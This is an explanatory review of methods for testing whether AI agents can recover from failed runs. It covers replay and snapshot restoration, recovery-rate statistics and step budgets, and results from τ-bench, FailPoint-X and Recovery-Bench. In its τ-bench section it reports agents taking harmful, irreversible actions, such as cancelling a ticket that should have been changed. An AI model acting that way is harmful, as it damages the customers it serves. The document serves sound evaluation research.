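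Each τ-bench task comes with reference actions that complete it correctly. Naagarajan and Streif run these actions on a fresh database to obtain the target state. They then search the failed run for the agent's earliest change after which the reference actions can no longer reach that target. They call the failure a *harmful action* if they find such a change, and an *omission* if the agent stopped while the target was still reachable. For example, cancelling a ticket that should have been changed may be a harmful action, while apologising and transferring the customer to a human without touching the booking is an omission.

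Of 596 failures, 66 (11%) contained a harmful action. In the other 530, the agent stopped, usually with a fluent reply and no error message. Harmful actions were much more common in airline failures (36.4% of 154) than in retail failures (2.3% of 442).

All 596 failures came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that failed about 90% of its runs, so stronger agents may fail differently. In smaller samples on the airline tasks, the share of harmful actions was 25.6% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B and zero for Mistral-24B, which had 30 failures. The tendency to stop early therefore varies between agents, with no simple trend by size in these samples.

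The paper also gives the share of failures on other benchmarks in which some step put the goal out of reach. It is 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and 63.3% and 87.4% on the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. This definition comes from the caption. The column heading, "% recov.", suggests the opposite, the share of failures from which an agent could recover. Because the agents differ as well as the environments, these figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks by how easily agents recover.

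The test also depends on the reference actions. An agent might reach the goal by another route after a harmful action, perhaps by booking a new ticket to replace the one it cancelled, so some of the 66 failures may have been recoverable. Even when the goal is within reach, the agent may be unlikely to reach it. At step 19 of the scikit-learn run, the code was intact and the goal was as reachable as at the start, yet the agent's measured chance of success was zero.

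When an agent fails through an omission rather than a harmful action, there is no damaging step to label. Naagarajan and Streif by convention label the point where the agent gave up, which is either the transfer to a human or its last tool call. As a result, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, matches 96% of the labels in one set of retail failures. The same rule does little better than chance on failures with a confirmed harmful action, which tends to come in the middle of the run. An experimenter who uses such labels may therefore believe that most agents make a fatal mistake at the end, when the labels mostly mark where the agents stopped.

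When a run failed because of a harmful action, a replay test can restore the error and leave the recovering model to repair the damage, if repair is still possible, whereas after an omission the model only has to continue the unfinished work. If the source model ended the conversation by transferring the customer, the test has to start before the transfer, because afterward the recovering model has no customer to serve. A recovery rate that pools both kinds of failure could rise because a model gives up less often, even if it is no better at repairing mistakes.

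## How is the state at the failure restored, and how often does restoration fail?

Replaying the recorded actions restores the state of most failed runs. Shen and colleagues replayed 94 coding runs in full and reproduced 70 of them. Lim and colleagues replayed 80 phone runs up to the first error and reached the right state in 65. Saving copies of the environment during the original run can avoid failed replays, but the copies take up storage and don't capture everything.

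### What replay and snapshots restore

To restore the invoice agent's state after step 3 by action replay, the experimenter sets any random seeds that the task uses, then repeats the three recorded actions in a fresh container. The experimenter does not call the model, because its choices are already recorded.

A snapshot has to be planned in advance because the experimenter takes it while the original agent is working. They pause the environment after step 3, save a copy, and let the run continue. They can later start any number of environments from that copy.

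Replay repeats the actions and relies on them having the same effects. A snapshot keeps the effects, but only those inside the part of the system that the experimenter copied. The two methods therefore lose different things:

| Part of the state | Action replay | Container image | Virtual-machine snapshot with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Rebuilt, if the commands give the same results | Saved, except for folders mounted from outside the container | Saved |
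| Running programs | Started again, with new process numbers and timing | Lost | Saved |
| Databases | Rebuilt by repeating each change, perhaps with new record numbers and times | Saved, if the database has written its changes to files | Saved, if the database runs inside the machine |
| Open windows and unsaved text | Rebuilt, if each click lands on the same thing | Lost | Saved |
| Clock | Shows the time of the replay, unless the experimenter sets it | Shows the time of loading, unless the experimenter sets it | May resume at the saved time or jump to the present |
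| Random numbers | The same only if the program uses a fixed seed | Programs start a new sequence | Programs already running usually continue their old sequence |
| Responses from outside services | Requested again, and possibly different | Lost, unless a program stored them in a file | Kept if already received, but open connections usually break |

A container image suits an agent that edits files and runs commands that finish before the next step. It is a poor fit for desktop tasks, where much of the work may be in an unsaved document. Even for coding, it can leave out important running processes. If the invoice agent had started a web server at step 2, the image would include the server's files, but the server would no longer be running.

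The clock is easy to overlook when restoring the state. A replay in November can give a different result from the original run in October if the task refers to "next Friday" or a program checks whether a certificate has expired.

### Storage and time

Replay needs almost no storage beyond the starting image and the record of the run, but it takes longer when the restore point is later. Twenty continuations from step 40 require repeating 800 actions in total before the recovering models take over. If one of the 40 original actions ran a ten-minute test suite, repeating it twenty times adds more than three hours of computing time.

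Snapshots load quickly wherever in the run the restore point is. A container image stores only the files that differ from the image the container started from, so a small edit takes little space. However, each image saved from the same running container includes every change since the start. If the agent compiles a program at step 3 and produces 500 megabytes of files, ten later images will store those files ten times, taking 5 gigabytes. A virtual-machine snapshot may also have to store the machine's memory, which can add several gigabytes even if the agent has only opened a menu.

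The experimenter can save storage by taking snapshots at intervals and replaying the steps in between. Shen and colleagues replayed each run once and saved an image at the start, every 5 steps up to step 50, every 10 steps after that, and just before the last step. This produced 1,036 images, or about 15 for each run they could replay. To reach step 23, for example, they would load the image from step 20, repeat three commands, and save the result as a new image so that later continuations from step 23 needed no replay.

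With this arrangement, no continuation required replaying more than nine commands. The 47 analysed runs needed 15,576 continuations. If the average restore point had been step 30, replaying from the first step for each continuation would have taken about 467,000 commands.

These images are copies of the replayed environment, not the original one, so they are only as accurate as the replay that produced them.

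### Checking a coding replay step by step

When Shen and colleagues replayed a run, they gave each command its original time limit so that any command that had timed out would normally do so again. After each step, they compared the printed output and a *fingerprint* of the environment with the recording. The fingerprint consists of the list of files changed in the container (apart from caches and logs), the command's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and the project's changes as shown by git, a version-control program.

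Printed output rarely matches character for character. A test suite may print "14 passed in 0.52s" once and "14 passed in 0.61s" the next time. The researchers therefore wrote 26 rules that mask values such as times, durations, temporary folder names, memory addresses and process numbers before the comparison. They finalized the rules using scripted trial runs before the agent's first run, so they couldn't adjust them later to make a particular run's output match.

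The rules mask a value only if its context identifies it, as a label beside a process number does. An unlabelled random string is left in place and causes a mismatch. At the first mismatch, the researchers discarded the run and drew a replacement from failed runs of similar length that had ended in the same way. They did not try to repair the state, because continuations from a different state would not follow from the original run's history.

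They also accepted some differences in the order of the output. The counts they report for each comparison level add up to 70, so each replayed run appears to be counted once, under the loosest comparison it needed. If so, 28 runs matched exactly after masking, 32 had the same lines in a different order, and 10 had the same characters in a different order but not the same lines. Reordering is usually harmless, as when a command lists the same files in another sequence. But the loosest comparison would also treat "1 failed, 2 passed" and "2 failed, 1 passed" as the same output.

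Of the 24 runs that failed to replay, 22 printed different output, one returned a different success code, and one had a different list of changed files. The command at the first mismatch was a Python script in 7 runs, a test run in 7, `git stash` in 5, and a command that wrote a file in 5. The outputs contained random tokens, generated names, or the contents of collections that Python doesn't keep in a fixed order. `git stash`, which sets edits aside for later, can print an identifier that git calculates partly from the time, so a replay prints a different one.

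Many of these differences probably had no effect on the agent's chances of recovering. For example, a new identifier in a `git stash` message doesn't change the code. The 26% failure rate therefore probably overstates how often replay produced a meaningfully different environment.

The check can also miss real differences, because the list of changed files gives only names, and git's ordinary comparison shows contents only for files git already tracks. If the agent writes random test data to a new scratch file, the replayed file could have the same name but different contents. The difference would go unnoticed until a later command printed it.

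Replay is also more likely to fail the more steps it has to cover. Half of the first mismatches came at step 17 or earlier, and a quarter at step 9 or earlier. Roughly 88 of the 94 runs would therefore have replayed correctly up to step 8, whereas 70 replayed correctly to the end. An experimenter who needs only an early restore point can keep more runs by checking only the steps before it.

Longer runs weren't always harder to replay. Among the failed runs chosen for study, 18 of the 20 that had used all 100 steps replayed. Of those that ended with a submission, 17 of 24 shorter runs and 12 of 20 longer ones did. Shen and colleagues suggest that runs that hit the step limit seldom reach commands with unpredictable output, but they didn't test this. The groups are small, and the kind of project may matter more than the length. With the smaller Qwen agent, 72% of runs replayed, close to the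 74% for the main agent. Dropping the runs that failed to replay may make the remaining ones less representative.

### Replaying clicks and taps

In the coding runs, replay mostly failed because the output looked different. On phones and desktops, a small difference in the environment can change what an action does. A shell command includes the name of the file it changes, but a recorded tap is often just a position on the screen. If the order of a list has changed, the same tap opens something else and the rest of the replay goes wrong.

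In their phone tests, Lim and colleagues replayed each run in an emulator, software that imitates a phone, and accepted the replay if it reached the error state seen in the original. Fifteen of the 80 replays failed, mainly because the original runs had been affected by state left over from earlier tasks. The source models had worked through the tasks one after another, and Android sorts some lists by recent use. Replaying one task by itself left out the earlier activity, so apps and files appeared in different places.

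For these 15 cases, the researchers rebuilt the error state by hand, saved it as a snapshot, and changed the few details in the inherited history that no longer fitted. Because the snapshots are reconstructions, they may lack hidden state that the researchers didn't know to recreate. Snapshots from the original run would have been more accurate, but the experimenter would have to save many of them because nobody knows during a run which step will contain the first error.

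The phone replays succeeded slightly more often than the coding replays (81% and 74%), but the test for them was easier. They stopped at the first error, usually after a few steps, and had to match the state only at that point, while the coding replays had to match it at every step of runs that were often more than 50 steps long. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that phones are easier to restore.

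Bu and colleagues tried to prevent such differences in their desktop environments by turning off automatic updates and notifications. For GUI-RobustEval, human annotators also confirmed beforehand that each replay from the saved system reproduced the intended error. People have to judge this because the experts had corrected unrelated mistakes in the runs, and after a correction the recording no longer shows exactly what the screen should look like. Only verified cases entered the test, so the 1,216 cases in it can't show how often replay fails.

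Bang and colleagues instead rely on their filter, which requires three successful replays. This removes the least reliable runs, but three successes are limited evidence that a run replays reliably. A run that replays correctly half the time has a one in eight chance of passing, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37% (a one-sided 95% bound). The researchers therefore check again when they build each test, using a language model to confirm that the replay has reached the target state and, after the deliberate detour, the intended error state.

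Even an accurate restoration doesn't make the rest of the run repeatable. Lim and colleagues ran six models four times each with the same container image, app versions and seeds. The emulator draws the screen while the agent is working, so a screenshot can catch an animation halfway through. Caches and permission requests vary with the order of tasks, and some checkers depend on the time. The models' outputs vary too, because a server can compute slightly different results depending on which requests it processes together.

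The researchers conclude that starting from a restored state adds no further instability, but results varied more from restored states than from clean starts. The gap between a model's best and worst run averaged 2.4 percentage points from a clean start and 5.2 points from restored errors. Two models each passed the same number of tasks in all four clean-start runs, but their totals from restored states varied by 2 and 4 tasks out of 80. Part of the increase could come from the smaller number of tasks, or from error states where the odds of success are closer to even, but the comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from the restoration itself.

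### Why a matching screenshot does not prove a matching state

An experimenter who checks a restoration by comparing screenshots may accept a bad one, because screenshots don't show settings files, databases or the clipboard. They may also reject a good one, because a blinking cursor or the on-screen clock can make equivalent states look different.

Bang and colleagues define a match by what happens next. Write $s$ for the original state, $\hat{s}$ for the restored one, and $F(s, a)$ for the state that follows when action $a$ is executed in $s$. The restored state passes their one-step test if

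$$F(\hat{s}, a) = F(s, a)$$

for the next recorded action $a$. If the clipboard holds different text, for example, the two states look identical until the next action is to paste.

Specifying the correct state after every action is impractical, so RETRACE tests a restored state by executing all the remaining recorded actions and seeing whether the task's checker passes. The restored screen must also match the target. In RETRACE, the recovering model restores the state, but an experimenter could apply the same test to a state restored by replay or from a snapshot.

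The test can only detect differences that affect the remaining actions. If the agent changed a settings file that no later step reads, the task will still pass, but a recovering model that takes another route might be affected by the difference.

Bang and colleagues compared their combined test with human judgements of whether the restored and target states matched. It agreed with people better than a version without the screen comparison in 82% of cases, and better than a version without the replayed actions in 63%. It did better than GPT-5.4 as the judge in 54%, which is too close to half to show an advantage with 50 samples. If the annotators judged mainly by what they could see, the comparison would undervalue the part of the test that looks for hidden differences, so it is weak evidence of how well the method detects them.

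If a successful run passes again when replayed, that is good evidence that the environment was restored correctly, because many wrong states would have prevented success. The final outcome is much less useful for checking failures taken from real runs, because a failed run will probably fail again even from a badly restored state. The experimenter has to compare what happens at each step instead, as Shen and colleagues do.

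### Services that cannot be reset

Bang and colleagues point out that production websites often can't be reset, and that action replay has the same limitation because it has to start from a reset environment. For example, an experimenter can restore the agent's computer but not an online shop's records.

Suppose an agent buys the wrong part from a live shop at step 6, and the experimenter wants to test whether another model can fix the mistake. Replaying the run through step 6 would place the order again each time. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer avoids the extra orders, but all the continuations would share the same real shop account. Once one of them cancelled the purchase, the others would find it already cancelled. By the next day, the shop might also have dispatched the part or ended the login session.

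The simplest solution is to test without outside services. Shen and colleagues ran their containers without a network connection. This works for fixing bugs in a project whose software is already installed, but it excludes failures in which an agent sends the wrong message or changes an online account.

Another option is to bring the service inside the environment. The airline and shop in τ-bench, for instance, are databases that the experimenter can reload. A real shop is much harder to reproduce, and a simplified version may lack the page an agent needs to undo its mistake.

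Recorded responses can replace the live service up to the restore point. During the original run, software between the agent and the service saves every request with its response. In the replay, it returns the saved responses and sends nothing to the service, so the recovering model starts with a confirmed order without the experimenter buying another part. After the restore point, the model soon makes requests that have no recorded response. Recovery requires cancelling the order, for example, but the source model never tried to do that. Recordings can cover more of the recovery when an agent only reads pages, because the experimenter can save a whole set of them in advance.

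The experimenter needs a simulator for requests the source model never made. It can be an ordinary program or a language model that writes plausible responses. Dokme and colleagues' simulated customer plays this role in a conversation. A simulated shop must have a record of the earlier purchase, or its responses to the recovering model will show that no order exists. It should also follow the real service's rules for refunds and refusals. If it accepts a late cancellation that the real shop would reject, the recovery rate will be too high.

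An experimenter could combine the two methods, using recorded responses before the restore point and simulated ones afterwards. Some services provide test accounts, and running a few continuations in them would show whether the simulator makes recovery easier or harder.

### Restoring the history for a different model

If the source model is also the recovering model, the history needs no conversion, but it may still not match the environment. Shen and colleagues mask temporary folder names when they compare a replay with the original run, so a replay passes even if the original run created `/tmp/a81` and the replay created `/tmp/c26`. The resumed agent then reads `/tmp/a81` in its messages and may look for a folder that doesn't exist. This is probably rarely a problem, but when it is, it adds an error that the source model never made.

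A different model may use different action names, screen coordinates and ways of summarising its past. Lim and colleagues therefore keep a neutral record of each step, containing the action, the screenshots before and after it, the source model's original text and a short summary. They store positions as fractions of the screen. A tap at pixel (540, 1200) on a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels is stored as (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (500, 500) for a model that divides each side into 1,000 units.

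The software that rewrites these records for each recovering model also shortens the history to the number of steps that model normally keeps. Some agents also read a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. The researchers take this description from the restored phone instead of storing it, so that it describes the screen the agent is about to use.

The summary of each past step needs the most care, because the recovering model relies on it heavily. The researchers keep the source model's own summary only if it is plain prose that begins with a past-tense verb and still makes sense after they remove pronouns and statements of purpose. For example, they would shorten "Tapped Next to find the event in November" to "Tapped Next". They reject any summary that mentions an error, a replay or a recovery, because it would warn the model that something had gone wrong. Most summaries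 fail these rules, so the researchers replace them with a standard phrase for the type of action.

As a result, every recovering model treats the earlier steps as its own normal progress. It can neither adopt the source model's confused reasoning nor detect it.

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that converting their desktop records to each agent's format is a limitation. Each agent receives the same kind of conversion at every error depth, so a fall in its success rate at greater depths is still informative. Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because one agent's format may preserve more of the original history than another's.

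The length of the history an agent keeps can also affect the comparison between depths. If an agent keeps only its last three steps, the root-cause error is the most recent step at depth 0 but is no longer in the history at depth 5. A lower recovery rate at depth 5 could then come from the missing evidence as well as from the additional damage.

An experimenter can check the restoration procedure by running it from a clean start, with no recorded steps to restore. The results should match those of ordinary runs. Shen and colleagues did this for five runs and found no significant difference. The check is weak with about 8 runs on each side, since even 4 passes on one side and none on the other would not be a significant difference. It also can't detect replay errors, because no steps are replayed.

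Lim and colleagues tried to start 65 cases five steps before the first error, but used a clean start in the 44 where the error came too early. The results happen to provide a similar check. Five of the six source models scored within 14 percentage points of their ordinary clean-start rates on the full set of 80 tasks. But Gemini Flash 3.0 passed only 5 of the 65 cases (8%), compared with 40% of the 80 tasks in ordinary runs. Most of these runs did not include the recorded error or the converted history, so neither can explain such a low score. Some other difference in the set-up is the more likely cause, and it could also affect the model's scores from restored errors.

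## How is recovery measured from a restored state, and how many runs does it take?

The recovering model starts from each of $P$ restore points $K$ times. The experimenter records $y_{ik} = 1$ if continuation $k$ from point $i$ completes the task, and 0 otherwise. The recovery rate is the average:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{PK}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}.$$

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this formula with $K = 3$ in *FailPoint-X*, for a simulated robot arm. The model controlling the arm from camera images and a written instruction sometimes failed at tasks such as putting a book into a desk caddy. An annotator marked the interval in which each failure began. For each of 384 failures, the researchers restarted every version of the model they tested three times from the middle of that interval.

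A different measure, *Success@K*, is the share of restore points at which at least one of the $K$ continuations passes. If each continuation from a point passes with probability $p$, the chance of at least one pass is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 20\%$ and $K = 4$, that chance is 59%. The score rises with $K$ even though the model is no better, so results with different values of $K$ can't be compared.

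Success@K also depends on how a model's successes are distributed across restore points. Suppose one model passes 40% of the time from every restore point, while another passes 80% of the time from half the points and never from the rest. Both have a recovery rate of 40%, but their Success@4 scores are 87% and 50%. Success@K suits a system that can make several attempts and reliably recognise a good one. If the agent gets only one attempt, the recovery rate is the relevant measure.

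Papers can use similar names for different measures, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. In their summary of ordinary runs, Shen and colleagues give a "pass@8" of 0.51. That name usually refers to the share of tasks with at least one success in eight runs, but their agent passed at least once on 122 of the 150 tasks, or 81%. The 0.51 matches the share of tasks it passed all eight times, which was 77 of 150, or 51%.

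### Separating recovery from luck

A failed run shows only that the agent failed once. The invoice agent passes 60% of clean starts, so if the experimenter restores one of its failed runs to the beginning, about 60% of continuations will pass. These passes involve no recovery, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Chance also contributes to the score at later restore points, especially when the labelled error did little harm.

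Repeated runs can end differently even when the model's randomness is turned down. Zhuang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero in their main comparison and ran each of 656 combinations of task, model and strategy three times. In 25.3% of the combinations, the three runs did not all end with the same result.

In FailPoint-X, the original model passed 16.8% of restarts from its own failures without any further training, so a new version of the model has to be compared with 16.8% rather than zero. A few of these failures were probably just slow runs. The researchers counted a run as a failure if it hadn't finished within 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration, and 12 of the 384 runs reached the goal later.

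One control is to run continuations from the step before the error. If the invoice agent had passed only 20% of these instead of 55%, its 15% pass rate after the wrong edit would mainly reflect the task's difficulty. This control keeps the task and almost all of the history the same, but it doesn't measure how the model would do without the source model's earlier steps.

A clean start on the same task answers that question. Li and colleagues used clean starts together with another control, extra training on data that contained no recoveries. They had a person take over from the model's failures and finish the tasks, then trained one version of the model to imitate these recoveries. Another version received the same number of training updates on the original demonstrations:

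| Version of the model | Passes from restored failures | Passes from clean starts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 43.9% |
| Trained further on the original demonstrations | 16.3% | 46.2% |
| Trained on human recoveries | 46.3% | 14.0% |

More training on the demonstrations barely changed the recovery rate, so the gain in the last row must come from the recovery data. But the version that recovered best was by far the worst at doing the tasks from a clean start. Reporting only one column would have hidden this.

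The control runs have to be new because a harvest keeps only failures, so the recorded runs can't show how often the source model passes the task. Choosing restore points by their measured results causes a similar problem. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from the restart points they had chosen, it passed 39% of the time, below the 45% they had predicted from the original clean starts.

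In 13 of the 30 cases, the chosen restart point was step 0, so the new runs repeated the original test. The new pass rate was lower than the old one in nine of these cases and higher in none. The researchers had selected these cases partly because the old runs had been lucky.

### Two treatments from the same failed state

The experimenter can also give two agents identical copies of a failed state and change only the feature under test. Zhuang and colleagues did this to test their rewinding system. They collected 50 runs that had ended because the agent submitted its work five times in a row and failed the same requirement each time. They copied the agent's context and working directory from the end of each run, then started two new runs from that state, one that could rewind and one that could only continue.

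Both agents received a record of the repeated failure and a request to try something different. The agent that could only continue recovered in 4 of 50 cases (8%), while the agent that could rewind recovered in 15 of 50 (30%). Since a fresh attempt and a hint achieved 8% recovery without rewinding, only the other 22 percentage points can be credited to the rewinding system.

The paper doesn't give how many endpoints both agents recovered from, but it can be at most four. Among the endpoints where only one agent recovered, the split is therefore between 11 to 0 and 15 to 4 in favour of rewinding. If rewinding made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur between 0.1% and 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is somewhat weaker if several endpoints come from the same task, which is probable because the agent failed only about 31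 of the 82 tasks in a typical set of runs.

The two agents also differed in small ways besides the ability to rewind. Only one agent's instructions mentioned returning to an earlier point, and that instruction alone might have encouraged a more thorough change of plan. Neither agent had a step limit, so some of the gain could come from longer runs.

### More restore points or more continuations?

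Suppose an experimenter can run 240 continuations, either four from each of 60 restore points or one from each of 240. The better choice depends on how much difficulty varies between restore points and how much results vary between continuations from the same point.

Let $p_i$ be the true pass rate at point $i$, $\mu$ the mean of these rates, and $B$ their variance. The outcome of a single continuation from point $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $W$ is the mean of this variance over all points.

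The average of $K$ continuations from a randomly chosen point varies for both reasons. The choice of point contributes $B$, and the randomness of the continuations contributes $W/K$. Averaging over $P$ independently chosen points divides the total by $P$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{B}{P} + \frac{W}{PK}.$$

$B$ and $W$ add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$ because each result is a pass or a fail. When the mean recovery rate $\mu$ is 0.4, they add up to 0.24. If $B = 0.10$ and $W = 0.14$, the variance for 60 points with four continuations each is $0.10/60 + 0.14/240 = 0.00225$, a standard error of 0.047. For 240 points with one continuation each, the variance is $0.24/240 = 0.001$, a standard error of 0.032.

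| Restore points | Continuations from each | Total continuations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.032 |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 0.038 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.094 |

Extra continuations reduce only the second term. Even an unlimited number from each of the 60 points would leave a standard error of 0.041, which is still less precise than 240 single runs. About 107 points with one continuation each would be as precise as 60 points with four each.

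However, this comparison treats restore points as free. Each one requires a failed run, usually a label, and a successful restoration. If obtaining a point costs as much as $c$ continuations, the variance for a fixed total cost is lowest when

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{B}}.$$

With the values above and $c = 10$, the best number of continuations per point is about four. Li and colleagues generated 6,512 runs to obtain their 384 test failures, or about 17 runs for each. Their results from the original model suggest that $B$ and $W$ are about equal, so the formula again gives about four, close to the three they used. Some of the 6,512 runs were surplus, which would lower the best number slightly.

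The variance formula also assumes the restore points are independent, but many harvested failures come from the same few tasks. The FailPoint-X failures come from ten families of similar tasks. On the 240 failures at the three easier difficulty levels, the model trained on human recoveries passed 51.9% of restarts. If those 240 restore points were independent, the standard error could not exceed 3.2 percentage points.

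The researchers instead estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole families of tasks. Their 95% interval runs from 38.2% to 64.9%, a standard error of about 7 points. The gain over the version trained further on demonstrations ranged from −1.4 points in one family to +73.6 in another. More failures from the same ten families would do little to show how the model would perform on an eleventh.

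Comparing two models from the same restore points removes much of the variation between points, because an easy point helps both. Let $D$ be the variance of the difference between the models' true pass rates, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be their within-point variances. The variance of the measured difference is then

$$\frac{D}{P} + \frac{W_1+W_2}{PK}.$$

In the earlier example, if two models were tested on separate sets of 60 points, with four continuations from each point, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.067. If they shared the points and one was better by the same amount at every point, $D$ would be zero and the standard error would fall to 0.034. Only the total number of continuations would then matter. In practice $D$ is above zero, as the differences between the robot tasks show, so adding points still helps.

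### Finding the drop within one run

By contrast, an experimenter who wants to know where a particular run went wrong has to measure the pass rates at neighbouring steps of that run directly, and points from other runs don't help. The invoice agent's prefix value falls by 0.40 at the wrong edit, from 0.55 to 0.15. With four continuations on each side of the edit, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.31, almost as large as the drop. With 32 on each side, the standard error is 0.11.

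It would be wasteful to measure every step this precisely. The median run in the main study by Shen and colleagues was 75 steps long, so 32 continuations after each step would have required 2,400. They used an adaptive schedule that averaged 331, with a range of 200 to 496:

| Stage | What the researchers did | Average continuations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Ran 8 continuations from each saved point | 111 |
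| Narrowing | Took up to three pairs of neighbouring points where the pass rate fell by at least 0.25, and tested midpoints until the drop lay between consecutive steps | 35 |
| Confirmation | Raised both sides of the largest drop to 32 continuations | 72 |
| Point of no return | Raised points with no passes to 24 continuations, then searched backwards for the earliest one that met the threshold | 58 |
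| Labels | Ran at least 16 continuations before and after each step that a judge had marked | 55 |

The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations in total. A further 60 curves for the smaller agent took 20,720.

The 15% threshold determines how many continuations are needed to identify a point of no return. An agent with a true pass rate of 15% would fail all 8 screening continuations 27% of the time, so eight failures are weak evidence of a lower rate. It would fail all 24 only 2% of the time. A single pass among the 24 raises the upper confidence bound to 19%, which is above the threshold, so the point no longer qualifies.

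After the confirmation stage, the final decisive step had 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the others, the largest drop from screening shrank when the researchers added more continuations, and a different, less thoroughly measured drop became the largest. This is expected when choosing the largest of many noisy differences, and it helps explain why the full schedule rarely found the exact step in simulations.

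Dropping both the confirmation stage and the labels would reduce the average number of continuations to 147, but in the simulations this lowered the share of exact matches from 28% to 16%. Screening fewer points in each run worked better, because it needed 230 continuations and was as accurate as the full schedule without the labels, which used 276.

The researchers also screened 30 points twice with different random seeds, running eight continuations each time. The two pass rates were identical at 21 points, and the largest gap was 0.38. Most of these matches came from 15 points where the agent failed every continuation both times, often because the run was nearly over. At the 15 points where the agent passed at least once, the two rates matched only six times. The check gives no sign of a fault in the procedure, but it shows that eight continuations give only a rough estimate when the outcome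 is uncertain.

### How many steps the recovering model gets

A recovery rate also depends on the step limit. If a run with a limit of 100 steps resumes after step 80, the experimenter can allow the remaining 20 steps or set a new limit of 100. Allowing only the remaining steps shows what would have happened if the run had continued. A new limit is better for measuring whether the model can repair the damage, because the model is less likely to run out of steps before it finishes a good repair.

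In the main study by Shen and colleagues, 31% of the continuations used up their remaining steps and failed. The share was 6% when the original run had ended with a submission and 62% when it had also run out of steps. The prefix value can therefore fall late in a long run even if the agent makes no new mistake.

To measure this effect, the researchers screened ten runs again with a full 100 steps from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier location in six runs and moved later in four. In two of those four, it moved to the last step, which means the agent could still have finished the task from just before the end with more steps, so almost all of the loss came from running out of steps. For the smaller agent, 58% of continuations used up their steps, and the decisive step moved later in all ten runs the researchers checked.

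The step budget can change which model looks better. In one version of the FailPoint-X robot, the model proposes 32 short sequences of movements and a separate scoring model picks one. On the three easier levels, this version recovered from 26.4% of restarts within 100 steps, compared with 15.6% for the same model without selection. Within 1,200 steps, it recovered from 40.7%, compared with 51.9% without selection. Selection made successful recoveries faster but left more runs unfinished.

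Step limits also partly explain why the version trained on human recoveries scored poorly from clean starts. The person moved the arm slowly, and the model learned to do the same. Under a stricter limit of 1.1 times the average demonstration length, this version passed only 0.5% of clean starts, while the original model passed 33.6%. With 1,200 steps, the version trained on recoveries passed 14.0%, but 73.5% of its runs ended at the limit. Some of those runs were probably slow, while others had gone wrong.

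Li and colleagues let every continuation run for up to 1,800 steps and recorded when it succeeded, so a single set of runs gave the recovery rate at any shorter step limit. This works if the model behaves the same way regardless of the limit. It is less suitable for an agent that knows how many steps it has left and may submit early to avoid running out.

### Crashes and failed restorations

Some continuations produce no ordinary result because the restoration fails or the environment crashes. FailPoint-X counts errors in restoration, simulated physics or execution as failures and keeps the denominator fixed at three continuations per restore point. Shen and colleagues instead dropped runs that did not replay correctly and reran continuations in which the system had killed a process.

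A fixed denominator keeps inconvenient cases in the results, but it can also penalise a model for the experimenter's mistakes. If 26% of restorations failed, as in the coding replays, a model that recovered half the time from correctly restored states would score 37%. A difference of 20 percentage points between two models would shrink to about 15.

In FailPoint-X, all 10,368 restarts from failures matched the recorded simulator state exactly. For each version, between 37 and 72 of the 1,152 restarts ended in a physics fault, such as objects moving in impossible ways. Leaving out the affected pairs of runs changed each difference the researchers checked by at most 1.3 percentage points.

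Faults mattered more in the clean starts. Of the 437 starts the researchers counted as valid, 51 were unstable before the model did anything, and no version passed from any of them. Removing these starts raises the original model's score from 43.9% to 49.7%, and the score of the version trained on recoveries from 14.0% to 15.8%. Including them therefore shrank the measured gap between the two models by about four points.

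Dropping cases can bias the result in the other direction. Shen and colleagues excluded and reran 178 continuations in which a process was killed, mostly on one task where a natural but wrong fix creates an endless loop. The agent caused these crashes, so they were failures to complete the task. Rerunning them gave the agent another chance and could only raise the estimated pass rate. The excluded runs equal about 1% of all continuations, so the effect on the whole study is small, but it could be large for that task.

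If restoration fails before the recovering model takes over, the experimenter can drop that point for every model and report how many points were lost. After the model takes over, its own actions may have caused a crash, so it is safer to count the crash as a failure. When the cause is unclear, the experimenter can calculate the recovery rate twice, first counting all the crashes as failures and then counting them all as passes. For the original robot model, this gives a range of 16.8% to 22.4%.

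## What have tests on harvested failures found?

Most agents do worse when they take over a failed run than when they start the same task afresh, and the agents that do best from a fresh start are not always the best at recovering. The error causes only part of this drop in performance. In the test that best isolates the error's effect, performance dropped nearly as much when agents took over a run before anything had visibly gone wrong.

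### Failed terminal runs and their history

Letta built *Recovery-Bench* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. Five models took over failed runs from gpt-4o-mini, a small and weaker OpenAI model. They passed 11.2% of tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest original score (34.8%) but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, although its original score was only 20.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest original score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1.

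The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% probably overstates the effect of the errors. Letta describes the baseline as the original Terminal-Bench setting, not as clean starts on the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed. If the baseline covers the whole benchmark, the recovery tasks are harder even from a clean start.

Letta also claims that resilience to earlier mistakes is not correlated with problem-solving strength, but five models are too few to establish this. Even if their two sets of scores had zero correlation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.88 to 0.88. The abstract of *Recovery-Bench* for the NeurIPS 2025 conference makes the milder claim that recovery is a distinct measure of performance. Letta sells software that manages what agents keep in their context, so it has a commercial interest in the result. All five models tested on recovery date from 2025, so the scores are a historical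 baseline and not a guide to current agents.

The most useful part of the experiment varied how much of the earlier run's history the recovering model received. In some runs it got only the damaged environment, in others it also got a summary of the earlier actions, and in others the full record. The damaged environment alone lowered scores considerably, adding the summary lowered them further, and adding the full record lowered them most.

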